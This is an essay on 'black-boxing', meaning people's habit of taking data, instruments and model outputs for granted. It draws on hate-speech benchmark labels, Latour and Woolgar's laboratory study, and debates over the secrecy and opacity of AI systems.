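# Black-boxing in machine learning: when people take data and model outputs for granted and when they question them

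## What black-boxing means and how a classifier is made

Black-boxing is a term from the sociology of science. People black-box a fact, an instrument, a dataset or a model when they come to take its output for granted, and they open it when they start treating that output as something to investigate. The term describes particular people's attitude towards a thing. In machine learning, "black box" more often means a model whose workings nobody can follow, or whose owner keeps them secret, and these senses are easily confused. The ordinary work of building a program that flags hateful tweets illustrates the sociological sense.

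### From tweets to a score

A small team that wants such a program will almost certainly use supervised learning rather than write rules for what counts as hateful. They take a large number of tweets for which somebody has already recorded the right answer, "hateful" or "not hateful", and have an algorithm adjust a model until its answers agree with the recorded ones. Each tweet is an item, the recorded answer is its label, and whoever assigned the label is a labeller. Practitioners call the labels together the ground truth, or the gold standard. The finished model, which sorts new tweets into the same two categories, is a classifier.

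The team can download a benchmark, a shared set of tasks on which researchers compare models, instead of labelling data themselves. *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) combines seven existing tweet classification tasks. Its hate speech part has 9,000 tweets for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,970 for testing.

During training the algorithm has the model guess the label of a tweet, compares the guess with the recorded label, shifts the model's internal numbers a little so that the guess would have come out closer, and moves on to the next tweet, for as many rounds as it takes. The validation tweets help the team decide when to stop and which version to keep. The test tweets are the held-out test set. The team keep them out of training altogether, so that a model cannot score well on them by having memorised them. The simplest score is accuracy:

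accuracy = (test tweets on which the model's answer matches the label) ÷ (all test tweets)

Accuracy measures how often a model's output matches the label, whether or not the label is right. *HateXScore* (2026), a paper on judging the explanations that models give for flagging hate speech, includes a post from the Latent Hatred dataset that reads "hate white people" and is labeled "non-hateful". The model under test classified the post as hateful, which counts as an error when accuracy is calculated.

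A classifier's accuracy also depends on the proportion of hateful tweets in the test set. TweetEval's hate task comes from HatEval, a research competition, and *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019) describes how the organisers built the dataset. The English test set had 1,260 hateful tweets and 1,740 others, so a program that always answers "not hateful" is right 58 per cent of the time. The organisers had deliberately raised the proportion of hateful tweets. Only about a tenth of the tweets in their whole annotated collection were hateful, and on that mix the same program would be right about 90 per cent of the time.

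They therefore ranked the entries by another score, macro-averaged F1. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the tweets given that label by the model that do carry it, and recall (R) is the share of the tweets carrying the label that the model found. The F1 for each label is 2PR/(P + R), and the macro-average is the mean of the two F1 scores. The program that always answers "not hateful" gets 0.73 for "not hateful" and 0 for "hateful", an average of 0.37. This is a fairer score for the program, though F1 still measures only agreement with the labellers.

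By this point the team have a number they could publish, and nobody has asked who did the labelling.

The benchmark's own paper would not have helped them much, because Barbieri and colleagues describe the hate task in only two sentences, which name the target groups (immigrants and women) and the competition. Basile and colleagues describe how the tweets were labelled. At least three untrained workers on the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight judged each tweet, using written guidelines with a definition and examples. Two people with long experience of such work then labelled every tweet again, and the organisers chose the final label by majority from the crowd's label and the two experts' labels.

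That procedure is fairly careful, but at each handover somebody accepts earlier work without examining it. The organisers checked the crowd but used the platform's default rule for combining votes. Each released label is just a 1 or a 0, so anyone who downloads the file accepts the majority's view without seeing whether the final vote was split. The team accept the file as the benchmark's makers packaged it, along with a definition they may never have read. "Not hateful" here means not hateful towards women or immigrants. In *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection*, Stappen, Brunn and Schuller (2020) reproduce a tweet from the set that viciously abuses a man and is labelled "not hateful" because of this definition.

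The held-out tweets normally get their labels by the same process as the training tweets, so testing doesn't reveal mistakes that the labellers made consistently. The model learns these mistakes and scores higher for repeating them. Other people then accept the score or reuse the test set. *Prompt Selection Matters* (2024), a study of language models as labellers, uses the same 2,970 tweets to grade the models' labels. Its list of datasets gives the names of the two labels and the number of tweets, but omits the restriction to women and immigrants.

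### The engineers' box

The phrase "black box" comes from electronics. An engineer drawing a complicated machine represents a group of parts as a single box, labeled with what the group should do. Cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in machines and living things, adopted the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. Petrick's *Building the Black Box* (2020) describes how they used it in varied ways, including to model the human brain.

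In the 1961 preface to the second edition of his book (Wiener (1948), *Cybernetics*), the mathematician Norbert Wiener defined a black box as a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, though we do not necessarily know what structure performs it. A white box is one that we have built to a known plan. To make a working equivalent of a black box, Wiener described feeding the same random noise into it and into a bank of white boxes, comparing the outputs, and adjusting the bank until it behaves like the black box. The equivalent's internal structure may be completely different from the original's. The hateful-tweet team treat their labellers in a similar way, fitting a model to pairs of tweets and labels without needing to know how anyone chose a label.

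In this sense, a box is black because someone does not know what happens inside it, and machine learning still uses the term this way. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) give the current version, in which we can see a model's inputs and outputs but not why it produces those outputs. Critics of algorithms have added the political complaint that black boxes block public scrutiny, as *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) points out. By 2024, the statement that AI models are black boxes sounded like a truism, according to *The Method of Critical AI Studies* (2024), which rejects it as false.

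The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, whom Paßmann and Boersma quote in *Unknowing Algorithms*, called a black box a "conventional agreement between scientists to stop trying to explain things at a certain point". People can withdraw such an agreement, and the sociologist Bruno Latour developed this idea (Latour (1987), *Science in Action*). He begins with John Whittaker, a computer scientist in Paris in 1985 who writes programs that display DNA. Whittaker treats both the double helix and his Eclipse computer as black boxes, since only their inputs and outputs matter for his work. In 1951 James Watson and Francis Crick were still trying to work out the shape of DNA, and in 1980 the computer was a tangle of cables and chips that dozens of engineers could not get to run for more than a few seconds.

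In the story, a maintenance man comes by every week to fix minor faults in the Eclipse, presumably with the casing off. The machine is still a black box, because nobody doubts what it computes.

### A relation between people and a thing

Geiger, Yu and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning in a short passage of *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2020), a survey of papers that train classifiers on tweets. About a quarter of the surveyed papers with newly made labels do not say who made them. They wrote the passage to introduce the survey and explain what they meant by their complaint that researchers routinely black-box the making of ground truth.

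Geiger and colleagues study what people do and do not take for granted while they build a classifier. They first set aside two other meanings of black-boxing. One concerns interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. The other concerns concealment, the deliberate withholding of code, data, models or documentation.

Their example comes from the laboratory that Latour and Steve Woolgar studied. Scientists there ordinarily trusted a mass spectrometer to turn samples into signals. When a result was drastically unexpected, they had to find out whether the machine was at fault or they had made a breakthrough. The spectrometer may not have changed since the day before, but people now treat its output differently. Black-boxing is therefore defined as "a relational concept, not an objective property". Opening the box is a "gestalt shift", like seeing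 a drawing of a duck as a rabbit, and need not involve examining technical internals.

In the tweet case, the team open the black box of their labels when one of them asks who decided the labels and looks up the competition paper. She does this without examining the model. A colleague might spend a month working out which words influence the model's outputs, but the labels are still a black box to him if he never wonders whether they are right.

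Geiger and colleagues add that black-boxing is not a fault in itself. A team that questioned every label and every line of borrowed code would never train anything. Doboszewski and Elder defend a similar view for astronomy, arguing that scientists can rely on a method nobody can follow, provided that other methods independently check its results. They call this establishing reliability without opening the black box, although in the relational sense, running the check does open it.

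Geiger and colleagues focus on who gets to be sceptical about data and who has to suspend disbelief, carrying on as if the data were sound without being able, or allowed, to check. HatEval provides a small example. At the platform's request, the organisers supplied "correct" answers for testing the workers. The experts could outvote the crowd's label if they disagreed with it, but a worker who disagreed with a preset answer presumably just looked less reliable.

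### One dataset, closed and open

If black-boxing is a relation, then "this dataset is a black box" is an unfinished sentence. It needs a person and a date.

In 2020, two groups working with the HatEval tweets found that models did far worse on the English test set than expected. Barbieri and colleagues saw the F1 score (now out of 100) of the model with the best validation result fall from 77.8 to 52.3. A simpler model fell from 73.1 to 36.7, about the score for answering "not hateful" every time. They attributed the drop mainly to the organisers having collected the tweets at different times, credited the organisers with that explanation, and kept the task in their benchmark.

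Stappen and colleagues had noticed that entries to the competition averaged 44.84 on English and 68.21 on Spanish. They found no explanation in the organisers' paper, so they looked for one themselves. They trained a simple classifier, which caught 94 per cent of the hateful test tweets but also wrongly flagged 1,564 of the 2,971 tweets in the test set as hateful. They kept seeing the same few phrases in the false alarms they read, so they counted how often tweets with those phrases were labelled "hateful".

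| Tweets containing | Hateful in training and validation | Hateful in test |
|---|---|---|
| "build the wall" or "build that wall" | 97% | 35% |
| "MAGA" | 88% | 29% |
| "illegal aliens" | 89% | 33% |
| a common sexist slur | 79% | 46% |

So the same test set was open for one group and, as far as their paper shows, largely closed for the other. It had also been closed for Stappen and colleagues at first. They ran initial tests on the data as it came and only later suspected it, though the tweets and labels had not changed.

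They suspected the way the organisers had collected or divided the tweets, so they pooled the English set and split it again, with an even mix of the telltale phrases in each portion. Most scores rose; one classifier built on the language model BERT went from 60.55 to 69.04. They left every label as it was, so they seem to have questioned how the tweets were collected and divided while taking the labels for granted. Yet the labelling could also explain the figures in the table, if whoever labelled the test tweets was slower to call something hateful. Splitting the tweets again would then have spread the inconsistency evenly, and the scores would probably have risen just the same. The explanation based on collection dates also has a problem. According to Basile and colleagues, the older material was mostly training tweets about women, while the sharpest changes in the table concern immigration.

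*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) examines the labels themselves in another dataset, HateXplain. A model disagreed with the labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reread those 597 posts and judged 335 of them problematic. These counts don't give an error rate for the dataset, because the researchers reread only the disagreements and would have missed any wrong labels that the model had learned to reproduce.

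A black box can also be closed before people first encounter it. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) applies Latour's term to students who memorise derivations and never get to curate a dataset or train a model. This stretches the term a little, because people who never work with data hardly rely on it. But these students may well carry the habit of taking data for granted into jobs where they do work with it.

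A claim of this kind needs evidence about people, which is harder to get than evidence about a file. Barbieri and colleagues do not mention the labellers, but they may have read the organisers' account closely and found the procedure sound. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their survey, since they could examine only the papers and not the studies behind them. To learn whether people doubt a result, a researcher has to watch them at work, as Latour and Woolgar did.

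## How a laboratory stops questioning an instrument or a fact

In October 1975 the philosopher Bruno Latour moved into an office in a Salk Institute laboratory that studied brain hormones. He stayed for twenty-one months, listening to discussions, reading drafts and working part-time as a technician. In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar (1979) used his notes to describe how the people there turned doubtful readings into facts so accepted that nobody mentioned them.

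### Rats, tubes and curves

The laboratory spent about $1.5 million a year so that twenty-five people could produce forty papers. Latour and Woolgar write that its members looked to a newcomer like "compulsive and almost manic writers". They numbered tubes, filled logbooks and pencilled figures on rats' fur.

In a typical experiment, technicians inject rats and draw samples from them, then spend a week mixing, shaking and chilling the tubes, at a cost of several hundred dollars. A machine turns the samples into a sheet of figures, and the tubes go in the bin. A computer turns the figures into a data sheet, and somebody files the figures. A technician then draws a single curve from several data sheets, which are also filed, and the scientists in the offices discuss the curve.

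Latour and Woolgar define an inscription device as any apparatus, or combination of apparatus, that turns a material substance into a figure or diagram which someone in the offices can use directly in an argument. One such device, a test for a hormone, took five people three weeks and filled several rooms. A centrifuge on its own doesn't count, because it only turns one material into another.

Once the curve exists, people talk about it as though the substance itself had produced it, and they treat the week of work behind it as merely technical. Late in the book, a thought experiment describes someone creeping in at night and peeling the labels off every sample in one of the refrigerators. By the book's estimate, the staff would need at least five years, and perhaps fifteen, to work out which sample was which, because almost everything they knew about the samples was written on the labels.

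### Five kinds of sentence

The scientists' end product was sentences, which Latour and Woolgar sort by how heavily each is qualified. They use the term "modality" for a qualifying phrase such as "X reports that", "it is likely that" or "has now been confirmed". Each modality reminds the reader that somebody had to establish the point.

Latour and Woolgar's main example is the structure of TRF, or thyrotropin releasing factor. TRF comes from the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, and makes the pituitary gland release the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. It turned out to be a chain of three amino acids with both ends chemically altered, written Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2. They do not go through the case type by type, but wordings from their history of TRF fit the scheme well enough.

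| Type | Kind of sentence | The structure of TRF in such a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A guess, often at the end of a paper | Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2 would be an interesting structure to try |
| 2 | A claim, with remarks about the evidence | The properties of TRF match those of Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2 most closely |
| 3 | A statement with its source attached | Guillemin and Schally have established that TRF is Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2 |
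| 4 | A plain statement, as in a textbook | TRF is Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2 |
| 5 | No statement at all, because everyone relies on it | "We thank Dr. X for making TRF available to us" |

People notice a type 5 statement only when an outsider doesn't understand it. One scientist was excitedly explaining how some rats behaved in "the grid test" when a colleague from another field asked what that was. The scientist, taken aback, described the test like a teacher reading from a textbook, then resumed his argument as excitedly as before.

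Doubt can return just as quickly. When a researcher described a test involving the hormone LH, his colleague John interrupted to say that melatonin inhibits LH, so the test might simply be measuring melatonin. John was questioning an assumption the researcher had not stated, and he did so by treating melatonin's effect on LH as a fact. The researcher questioned that claim in turn, replying that he did not believe the melatonin data.

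Latour and Woolgar admit that grammar alone does not determine how factual a statement is. A reference to an earlier paper may weaken a claim by reminding readers that fallible people made it, or it may be the claim's only support. Readers need to know the context to tell which.

### How TRF got its formula

In the early 1960s, specialists agreed that the brain controlled the thyroid hormone, but nobody had identified the substance responsible. Roger Guillemin's team separated brain extract into fractions and tested each one biologically. If a fraction's curve clearly differed from the control curve, they said the fraction had "TRF-like activity". At that stage, "TRF" meant this difference between two curves. Unlike most such differences, it kept appearing when researchers repeated the test.

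Guillemin then made claims about such substances much harder to establish. In a 1963 review, he listed fourteen criteria that anyone announcing a new releasing factor would have to meet, and meeting them took equipment, staff and enormous numbers of animal brains. A chemist working for a rival in England gave up because his side could not match American funding. A Japanese researcher, Schibuzawa, had already announced that he had isolated TRF. Other laboratories found no activity in his samples, and he published nothing more on it after 1962. According to Latour and Woolgar, later work proved him right on everything except the list of amino acids.

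In 1966 Guillemin's team treated TRF with enzymes that digest peptides (short chains of amino acids), and it still worked. The team concluded that TRF might not be a simple peptide. That same year, a competing team under Andrew Schally found three amino acids in equal amounts in its own purified samples, making up 30 per cent of the weight. TRF is in fact made from these three amino acids, but Schally trusted Guillemin's suggestion more than his own measurement. He ordered eight synthetic compounds made from the three, found that none of them worked, decided that the other 70 per cent must be essential, and dropped the matter.

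By January 1969 the funding agencies had lost patience. They summoned researchers in the field to a meeting in Tucson and threatened to withdraw their money. Guillemin's chemist, Roger Burgus, reported the same three amino acids, which now made up about 80 per cent of the weight. He said the enzymes' failure was unsurprising given what the molecule contained. Schally later recalled thinking "we were on the right track all along in 1966".

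Burgus's team linked the three amino acids in all six possible orders. None of the chains worked, the same result that had made Schally give up. Burgus's team took this to mean that one end of the chain needed altering. After they altered it, exactly one of the six worked, and when they altered the other end too, the compound behaved almost exactly like natural TRF.

Burgus took the "almost" seriously, and in a paper that July his team listed this compound, the correct one, among the things that TRF was not, because they had seen slight differences between it and natural TRF. Schally's collaborators declared the two identical in a paper submitted in September. Burgus did not accept their evidence and held out for a better instrument, a mass spectrometer. That same month he got a reading for natural TRF, and nobody in the field could find a difference that mattered between it and the reading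 for the synthetic compound.

Scientists then stopped writing that TRF was "like" the compound and wrote that it was the compound. Latour and Woolgar call what followed splitting and inversion. In splitting, people began to see an object and a statement about it, where before there had been only a disputed statement. In inversion, they explained the statement by the object, reasoning that everyone says TRF has this structure because it does.

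People could give the eight-syllable name over the telephone, and anybody could order the substance from a chemical company. Fewer than 25 people had written the papers on isolating it, but by 1975 the substance appeared in the titles of 698 articles. Most were by people who wanted a pure ingredient for experiments about something else, and they cited its discoverers less and less.

The tweet labels in the HatEval competition lost their modalities much more directly, because the file stored them as 1s and 0s and had no column for qualifications. Claims about TRF had lost theirs because the people best placed to object had run out of objections.

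### Why nobody argued with the mass spectrometer

A mass spectrometer identifies a substance by breaking it up and sorting the fragments by mass. In the kind that Burgus used, the operator vaporises the sample and fires electrons at it, which leaves charged fragments. Electric or magnetic fields then separate the fragments by their ratio of mass to charge, and the machine records a peak for each kind. Two samples with the same pattern of peaks are very probably the same substance. TRF did not vaporise, and Burgus's team spent months solving that problem.

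Schally's side had relied on thin-layer chromatography. The chemist puts a spot of each sample on a coated plate, lets a solvent creep up it, and compares how far the spots travel. Different substances can travel the same distance, so a match is open to dispute. Latour and Woolgar write that if someone shows a slide of such spots, ten chemists will stand up and say that this is not a proof. They are unlikely to object to a spectrum, because they would have to challenge the physics behind the machine that produced it.

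Physicists had once argued over that physics, but by then it was about fifty years old and came built into an instrument, with a computer that did most of the first interpretation. Latour and Woolgar call this process reification. People settle a dispute in one field, a manufacturer builds the result into a machine, and people in another field use the machine to settle disputes of their own. Another such instrument rests on some twenty years of research in basic physics, but a laboratory member called Albert could use it to check the purity of compounds while knowing little more than the general principles. He also spent a year adapting a new purification method to the group's needs. Once it worked, he handed it to a technician, and from then on everybody regarded it as purely technical.

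*Laboratory Life* argues that scientists stop questioning something when contesting it becomes too difficult. A note to the last chapter says that a chemist could in principle contest an argument based on a mass spectrometer, but that changing the underlying theory would be so difficult that in practice nobody will, except perhaps in a scientific revolution. The note describes the machine as "no more truthful" than chromatography, only "more powerful".

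In the next note, Latour and Woolgar answer the sociologist Richard Whitley, who complained in 1972 of "black boxism" among his colleagues. He said sociologists had left the content of scientific knowledge alone, as if it were sealed off from social explanation. Latour and Woolgar agree, but say he overlooked that scientists make black boxes themselves, and that separating knowledge from the circumstances of its creation occupies them "the majority of the time". They give no count to support that figure of speech, though a rough one might have been possible, since Latour sat in the laboratory with a watch and noted who did what and when.

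Another explanation is that the chemists stopped arguing because the spectrometer gave better evidence. Latour and Woolgar nearly concede this. They define a "hard" technique as one that rules out more alternative explanations in advance, and Burgus wanted the spectrometer because it "eliminates all but a few possibilities". Most people would call that a good reason to believe a result. In the TRF case, the conclusion that would have taken great effort to contest was also well supported, so the case can't show that the effort alone ended the argument.

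The effort of checking also fails to explain why people accept claims that would be easy to check. Another note in *Laboratory Life* compares articles on two hormones. Somatostatin mattered for treating diabetes, and people checked each of the group's articles on it carefully. They at first accepted articles on endorphin as fact, however wild the conjectures. This footnote covers one field and gives no figures, but it suggests that people may also leave a claim unquestioned because they have too little at stake.

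Working relationships, as well as money and physics, can discourage scientists from questioning a method. A visitor called Hills once spent an hour presenting his method to the group, hoping for help in isolating a controversial substance. John found him entirely unconvincing but asked only a few mild questions, ending with "Hum, that's interesting". He explained afterwards that his boss was eager to work with Hills. Anyone who heard only the conversation would have thought that John accepted the method.

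### A faulty machine or a discovery

Geiger and colleagues, who brought the relational definition into machine learning, illustrate it with a mass spectrometer in this laboratory. In their example, a drastically unexpected result forces the scientists to ask whether the machine is faulty or they have made a breakthrough. The history of TRF in *Laboratory Life* contains no such episode, and neither does the last chapter, which discusses black-boxing. In both, people use the spectrometer to end an argument.

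The closest example in the book involves a simpler machine, a physiograph, which records bodily responses as a line on paper. On a Tuesday the scientists took a peak in the line as a sign of a real substance. On Wednesday they attributed the peak to an unreliable physiograph. On Thursday a different batch of extracts gave a peak that they judged to be the same, and they began to believe in the substance again, but by Friday they no longer did.

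This is a less dramatic case of the same choice between fault and discovery. The scientists changed their minds about the machine on successive days, and on the Thursday they did so because of a second batch of extract, not because of anything they had found inside the casing. They also faced what Harry Collins named the experimenters' regress, in which people judge the apparatus by its result and the result by the apparatus. So Geiger and colleagues' point about attitude still holds, though their spectrometer story is better read as an illustration than as an event that Latour and Woolgar observed.

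### Watson's textbooks and Latour's projector

To separate how hard a fact is to contest from how strong the evidence for it is, we need a fact that was hard to contest and also wrong. Latour describes one in *Science in Action*. Whittaker could start from the double helix in 1985, but for James Watson in Cambridge in the early 1950s, the black boxes were facts in chemistry textbooks.

Watson was trying to fit together the four bases, the units that make up the genetic code. Each base can exist in slightly different forms, depending on where certain hydrogen atoms sit. He copied the forms from textbooks, found that each base paired with another of its own kind, and wrote a triumphant letter about it. Then Jerry Donohue, an American crystallographer who shared his office, told him that the textbook forms were wrong. Watson replied that several other books showed the same forms. Donohue said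 that chemists had been choosing them for years on very weak evidence.

Watson could not check this for himself, so he weighed up the man. Donohue had worked for years on the structures of small molecules and knew more about hydrogen bonds than anyone except Linus Pauling, and in six months Watson had never heard him hold forth on things he didn't understand. Watson gave up his scheme and cut new cardboard models in the forms that Donohue recommended. Adenine then fitted with thymine, and guanine with cytosine. (Latour and Woolgar, who tell the story too, pair thymine with guanine and adenine with cytosine, a slip that was still there in the second edition.)

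A fact may be hard to question even when the evidence for it is poor. The accepted fact here was poorly supported, but an outsider would still have found it hard to contest because every book on the shelf agreed with it. The difficulty also depends on who is doubting. Donohue already knew how weak the evidence was, and Watson could question the fact with almost no effort because he shared an office with Donohue. Maurice Wilkins, who was working on DNA in London, had no structural chemist in his laboratory to tell him the evidence was weak.

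The story comes from Watson's 1968 memoir, and Latour and Woolgar give good reason to be careful with such recollections. They watched a scientist called Spencer try a frog peptide to see how it affected rats' body temperature, largely because he had the peptide to hand, wanted a good test and had just read a paper describing one. Two months later Spencer described the experiment to them as a "logical idea" and "straightforward".

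In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour gives a simpler example of opening a black box. A lecturer is using an overhead projector, and everyone looks at the screen. Nobody thinks about the projector until it breaks down. Then repairers adjust the lens and check the bulb, and the audience remember that this single object consists of many parts, each with its own function and each able to fail. Some of those parts have parts of their own.

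The projector example makes opening a black box look easier than it usually is. When a projector breaks, the screen goes dark and everyone in the room notices. Nothing similar alerted Watson to the errors in his textbooks, and his first model fitted together beautifully. A hate speech classifier trained on bad labels will keep running too. The example may also mislead because the repairers look inside the machine, whereas Donohue got Watson to question the textbook forms with a remark across the office.

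### Techniques that never quite close

Molecular biologists often use plasmids, small rings of DNA, to carry genes into bacteria. They get the plasmids out again with a routine called the "plasmid prep", in which they grow the bacteria, break them open, and separate the plasmids from everything else. This is ordinary laboratory work, but in *The Sociology of a Genetic Engineering Technique*, Jordan and Lynch (1992) found that people performed it differently between laboratories and even between benches. Some kept steps that they could not justify and half-jokingly treated as ritual, and a prep could still fail for reasons that nobody could identify. Because of this variation and trouble, the prep does not look much like a black box, even though it is routine.

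*Laboratory Life* also describes a test for TRF whose instructions ran to six pages and read like a complicated recipe. The test depended on the skill of particular technicians and on serum from particular goats at particular times of year. A researcher called Slovik had another test that worked only in some places. Even his own technician could not make it work elsewhere until they had moved all the materials and equipment from Slovik's laboratory. Slovik later heard a student's talk on selenium and wondered whether selenium in the local water made the difference.

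One reply to Jordan and Lynch is that black-boxing concerns what people do with an output. A biologist who receives a tube of plasmid DNA may use it without questioning it, while the colleague who prepared it is still worrying about step four of the procedure. The relational definition allows the same preparation to be a black box for the biologist and still partly open to question for the colleague. Similarly, at the Salk Institute, technicians at the benches knew how easily a test could go wrong, while scientists in the offices received the resulting curve.

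But the reply does not justify the idea that a black box closes at a single moment. That idea fits TRF because a formula is short and stays the same whoever repeats it. A technique has to be performed each time by a particular person using particular goats, and each performance can raise new doubts. Anyone who treats TRF as the standard case will expect routine methods to be more settled than they are.

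### What Winner found missing

In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), the political theorist Langdon Winner criticized the sociology of technology that had grown up around the idea of opening black boxes, including Latour's work. He argued that these scholars explain carefully how a technology came to be but show little interest in how it then affects people's lives. In his view, they study the groups who took part in the decisions and overlook those who had no say. They also neglect deeper economic and cultural forces, and decline to judge whether any of this was good.

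Latour and Woolgar's account of TRF partly answers this criticism. It traces how funding affected the research, from the funding agencies' threat before Tucson to the English chemist who could not afford to compete. It also shows that Schally had the right amino acids in 1966 and dropped them because he trusted a rival, which makes the outcome harder to treat as inevitable. The account does not evaluate that outcome, but it helps critics who want to, because they first need to know that somebody made a decision.

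Winner has the stronger argument about the people left out. Latour and Woolgar changed names outside the historical chapter and used only anecdotes they thought unlikely to cause "social or political repercussions". Latour interviewed seven technicians just before they left the laboratory. Latour and Woolgar remark in a note that people usually underestimate the part technicians play in producing facts, then say they will not use the interviews.

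## Why secrecy, technical opacity and unquestioned use are confused

The chemists at the Salk Institute could have looked up how a mass spectrometer works, but they mostly had no reason to. People who deal with machine learning systems may have good reason to ask how a system works and still be unable to find out, because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for anyone to follow. Writers call all three situations black boxes, although publishing a secret, making sense of a complicated model and getting someone to question a familiar result are different tasks.

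### Three obstacles and an attitude

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque. Christin (2020) reviews them in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, a survey of how social scientists study such systems. The most familiar is intentional secrecy, where a company or public body guards its code and data as valuable property. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people can't read the code even when its owner publishes it. The third comes from machine learning itself. A training algorithm develops its own way of telling a hateful tweet from a harmless one "without regard for human comprehension", in Burrell's words, so a skilled programmer with full access may still not see why the model gave a particular answer. Christin adds size as a separate obstacle, citing Google's internet services, which rely on more than 2 billion lines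 of code. At that size, even the people who wrote a system may be unable to say which part of it produced a decision.

These are all obstacles to finding something out, whereas black-boxing depends on whether anyone is trying to find out. Workers who get their jobs through apps face every obstacle on Burrell's list. In the studies that Christin reviews, many of them complain that the algorithms that assign their work are impenetrable, so they are hardly taking the output for granted. The team that downloaded public, documented labels for hateful tweets faced almost none of these obstacles but still took the labels for granted.

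Opacity is better understood as a limit on what people are able to find out, which is Burrell's subject, and black-boxing as a matter of what they are inclined to question. Geiger and colleagues contrast a relation with an objective property, which suggests instead that opacity belongs to a system and black-boxing to the people around it. But two of Burrell's three kinds of opacity, secrecy and illiteracy, also depend on people. A company's code is not secret from its own engineers, and code is unreadable only to someone who hasn't learned the language. Only the third kind, the opacity of machine learning, comes close to being a property of the system, since even experts with full access can't overcome it.

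### Four cases

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. Her complaint eventually led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where she is called CK. Dun & Bradstreet, the company behind the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". If that was true, someone with the right figures could have worked out the score on paper. An expert appointed by a Vienna court later listed the information this would require: her data, the formula, the value assigned to each item, and the ranges within which different data count the same. The company said that it did not have to tell her anything more because the rest was a trade secret.

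A simple score of this kind is concealed without being technically opaque. The other combinations are just as easy to find.

| Case | Concealed? | Technically opaque? | Taken for granted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret but simple credit score | Yes | No | Yes, by a phone company that acts on it; no, by a customer who disputes it |
| A language model with downloadable weights | The weights, no; the training data, often yes | Yes | Yes, by a developer who builds on it untested; no, by a researcher probing it for errors |
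| A public, readable benchmark that everyone uses | No | No | Yes, by most people who report scores on it; no, by someone rereading the labels |
| A closed commercial model | Yes | Yes | Yes, by an office worker who pastes in its answer; no, by a colleague who checks it |

The last column has to say who it is about, as any claim about black-boxing does. The question about concealment also has to say what is concealed. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, for example, all let people download their models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Yet *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, gave these three an average of 30. Somebody who has the weights can run the model on their own machine and still have little idea what text it learned from.

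People can't follow a model's reasoning just because they have its weights. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) prefer to call deep learning models glass boxes in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal for certifying machine learning applications. Anyone can look inside and reproduce each calculation, but the calculations interact in too many ways for a person to understand the decision as a whole.

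TweetEval's hate task is a public benchmark, and its data is not technically opaque. A person who spent five seconds on each of the 2,970 test tweets could read them all, with their labels, in a little over four hours.

Disclosure is the remedy for concealment, and it would have solved most of CK's problem. It does much less for technical opacity, because someone who receives billions of weights still can't tell why the model gave an answer. Explaining that takes interpretability research, which adds nothing when a score is simple enough to calculate by hand. Neither remedy helps with the benchmark, which is already public and legible but needs someone to question whether its labels are right. A closed commercial model may need disclosure, interpretability research and questioning. The questioning usually has to come first, because people seldom demand an explanation of a result they already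 believe.

### Why people run them together

The confusion comes partly from the shared term "black box". Wiener's definition did not depend on why we don't know what is inside, and later writers inherited a term that applies equally well to a secret system and an incomprehensible one.

The conditions also look the same from outside. CK could not have told from her refusal whether it came from a secret three-line formula or from a large neural network that its own developers did not understand.

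Research on holding algorithms to account mostly starts where CK did. Its best-known book is *The Black Box Society* (2015) by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, about companies that know a great deal about people who know very little about them. Longo and Kudina quote his definition of a black box in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*. We can see what goes in and what comes out, but "we cannot tell how one becomes the other". Christin summarises the book as describing decisions hidden "behind corporate walls and layers of code", a phrase that combines secrecy and complexity. That is reasonable for someone who has just been refused a loan, because both do the same damage, but the difference matters when people choose a remedy.

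Starting from an outsider's view also hides unquestioned use. An outsider who calls a system a black box is complaining about it, and so no longer takes its output for granted. People who have black-boxed something in the relational sense would not think of using the term. Probably nobody at the phone company described the credit score as a black box, because they saw it as just the credit score.

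### Whether firms disguise a choice as a limit

The confusion may also suit companies. If people think of AI as a mystery, a firm can describe what it has decided not to publish as something nobody could know. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) accuses the industry of cultivating this confusion. He accepts that nobody can fully explain how the connections inside a large model produce its text. But people chose the training data, the standards for assessing it and the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, and their employers could publish all of these. He writes that when outsiders do not know the rules a system follows, it is "just a policy decision."

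That distinction is sound, but his evidence that companies exploit the confusion is weaker. He quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that developers do not understand how their own creations work, but concedes that this is accurate in context. He also quotes Amodei as saying that there is still no satisfying explanation for why models become intelligent when given enough data and computing power. In both remarks Amodei was discussing open scientific questions, not responding to someone who had asked what was in the training data.

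Comparing companies gives better evidence, because if one firm can publish a fact about its model, another probably can too. In the third and latest edition of their index, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its main sources of licensed data. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and its models may be easier to document than a popular chatbot, so its score doesn't prove that every company could reach 95.

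A company's own past is a fairer comparison. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three, though it presumably still knew how to measure them. Ritchie (2026) similarly argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies across the industry know how much computing power went into each of their leading models and could publish the figures at once.

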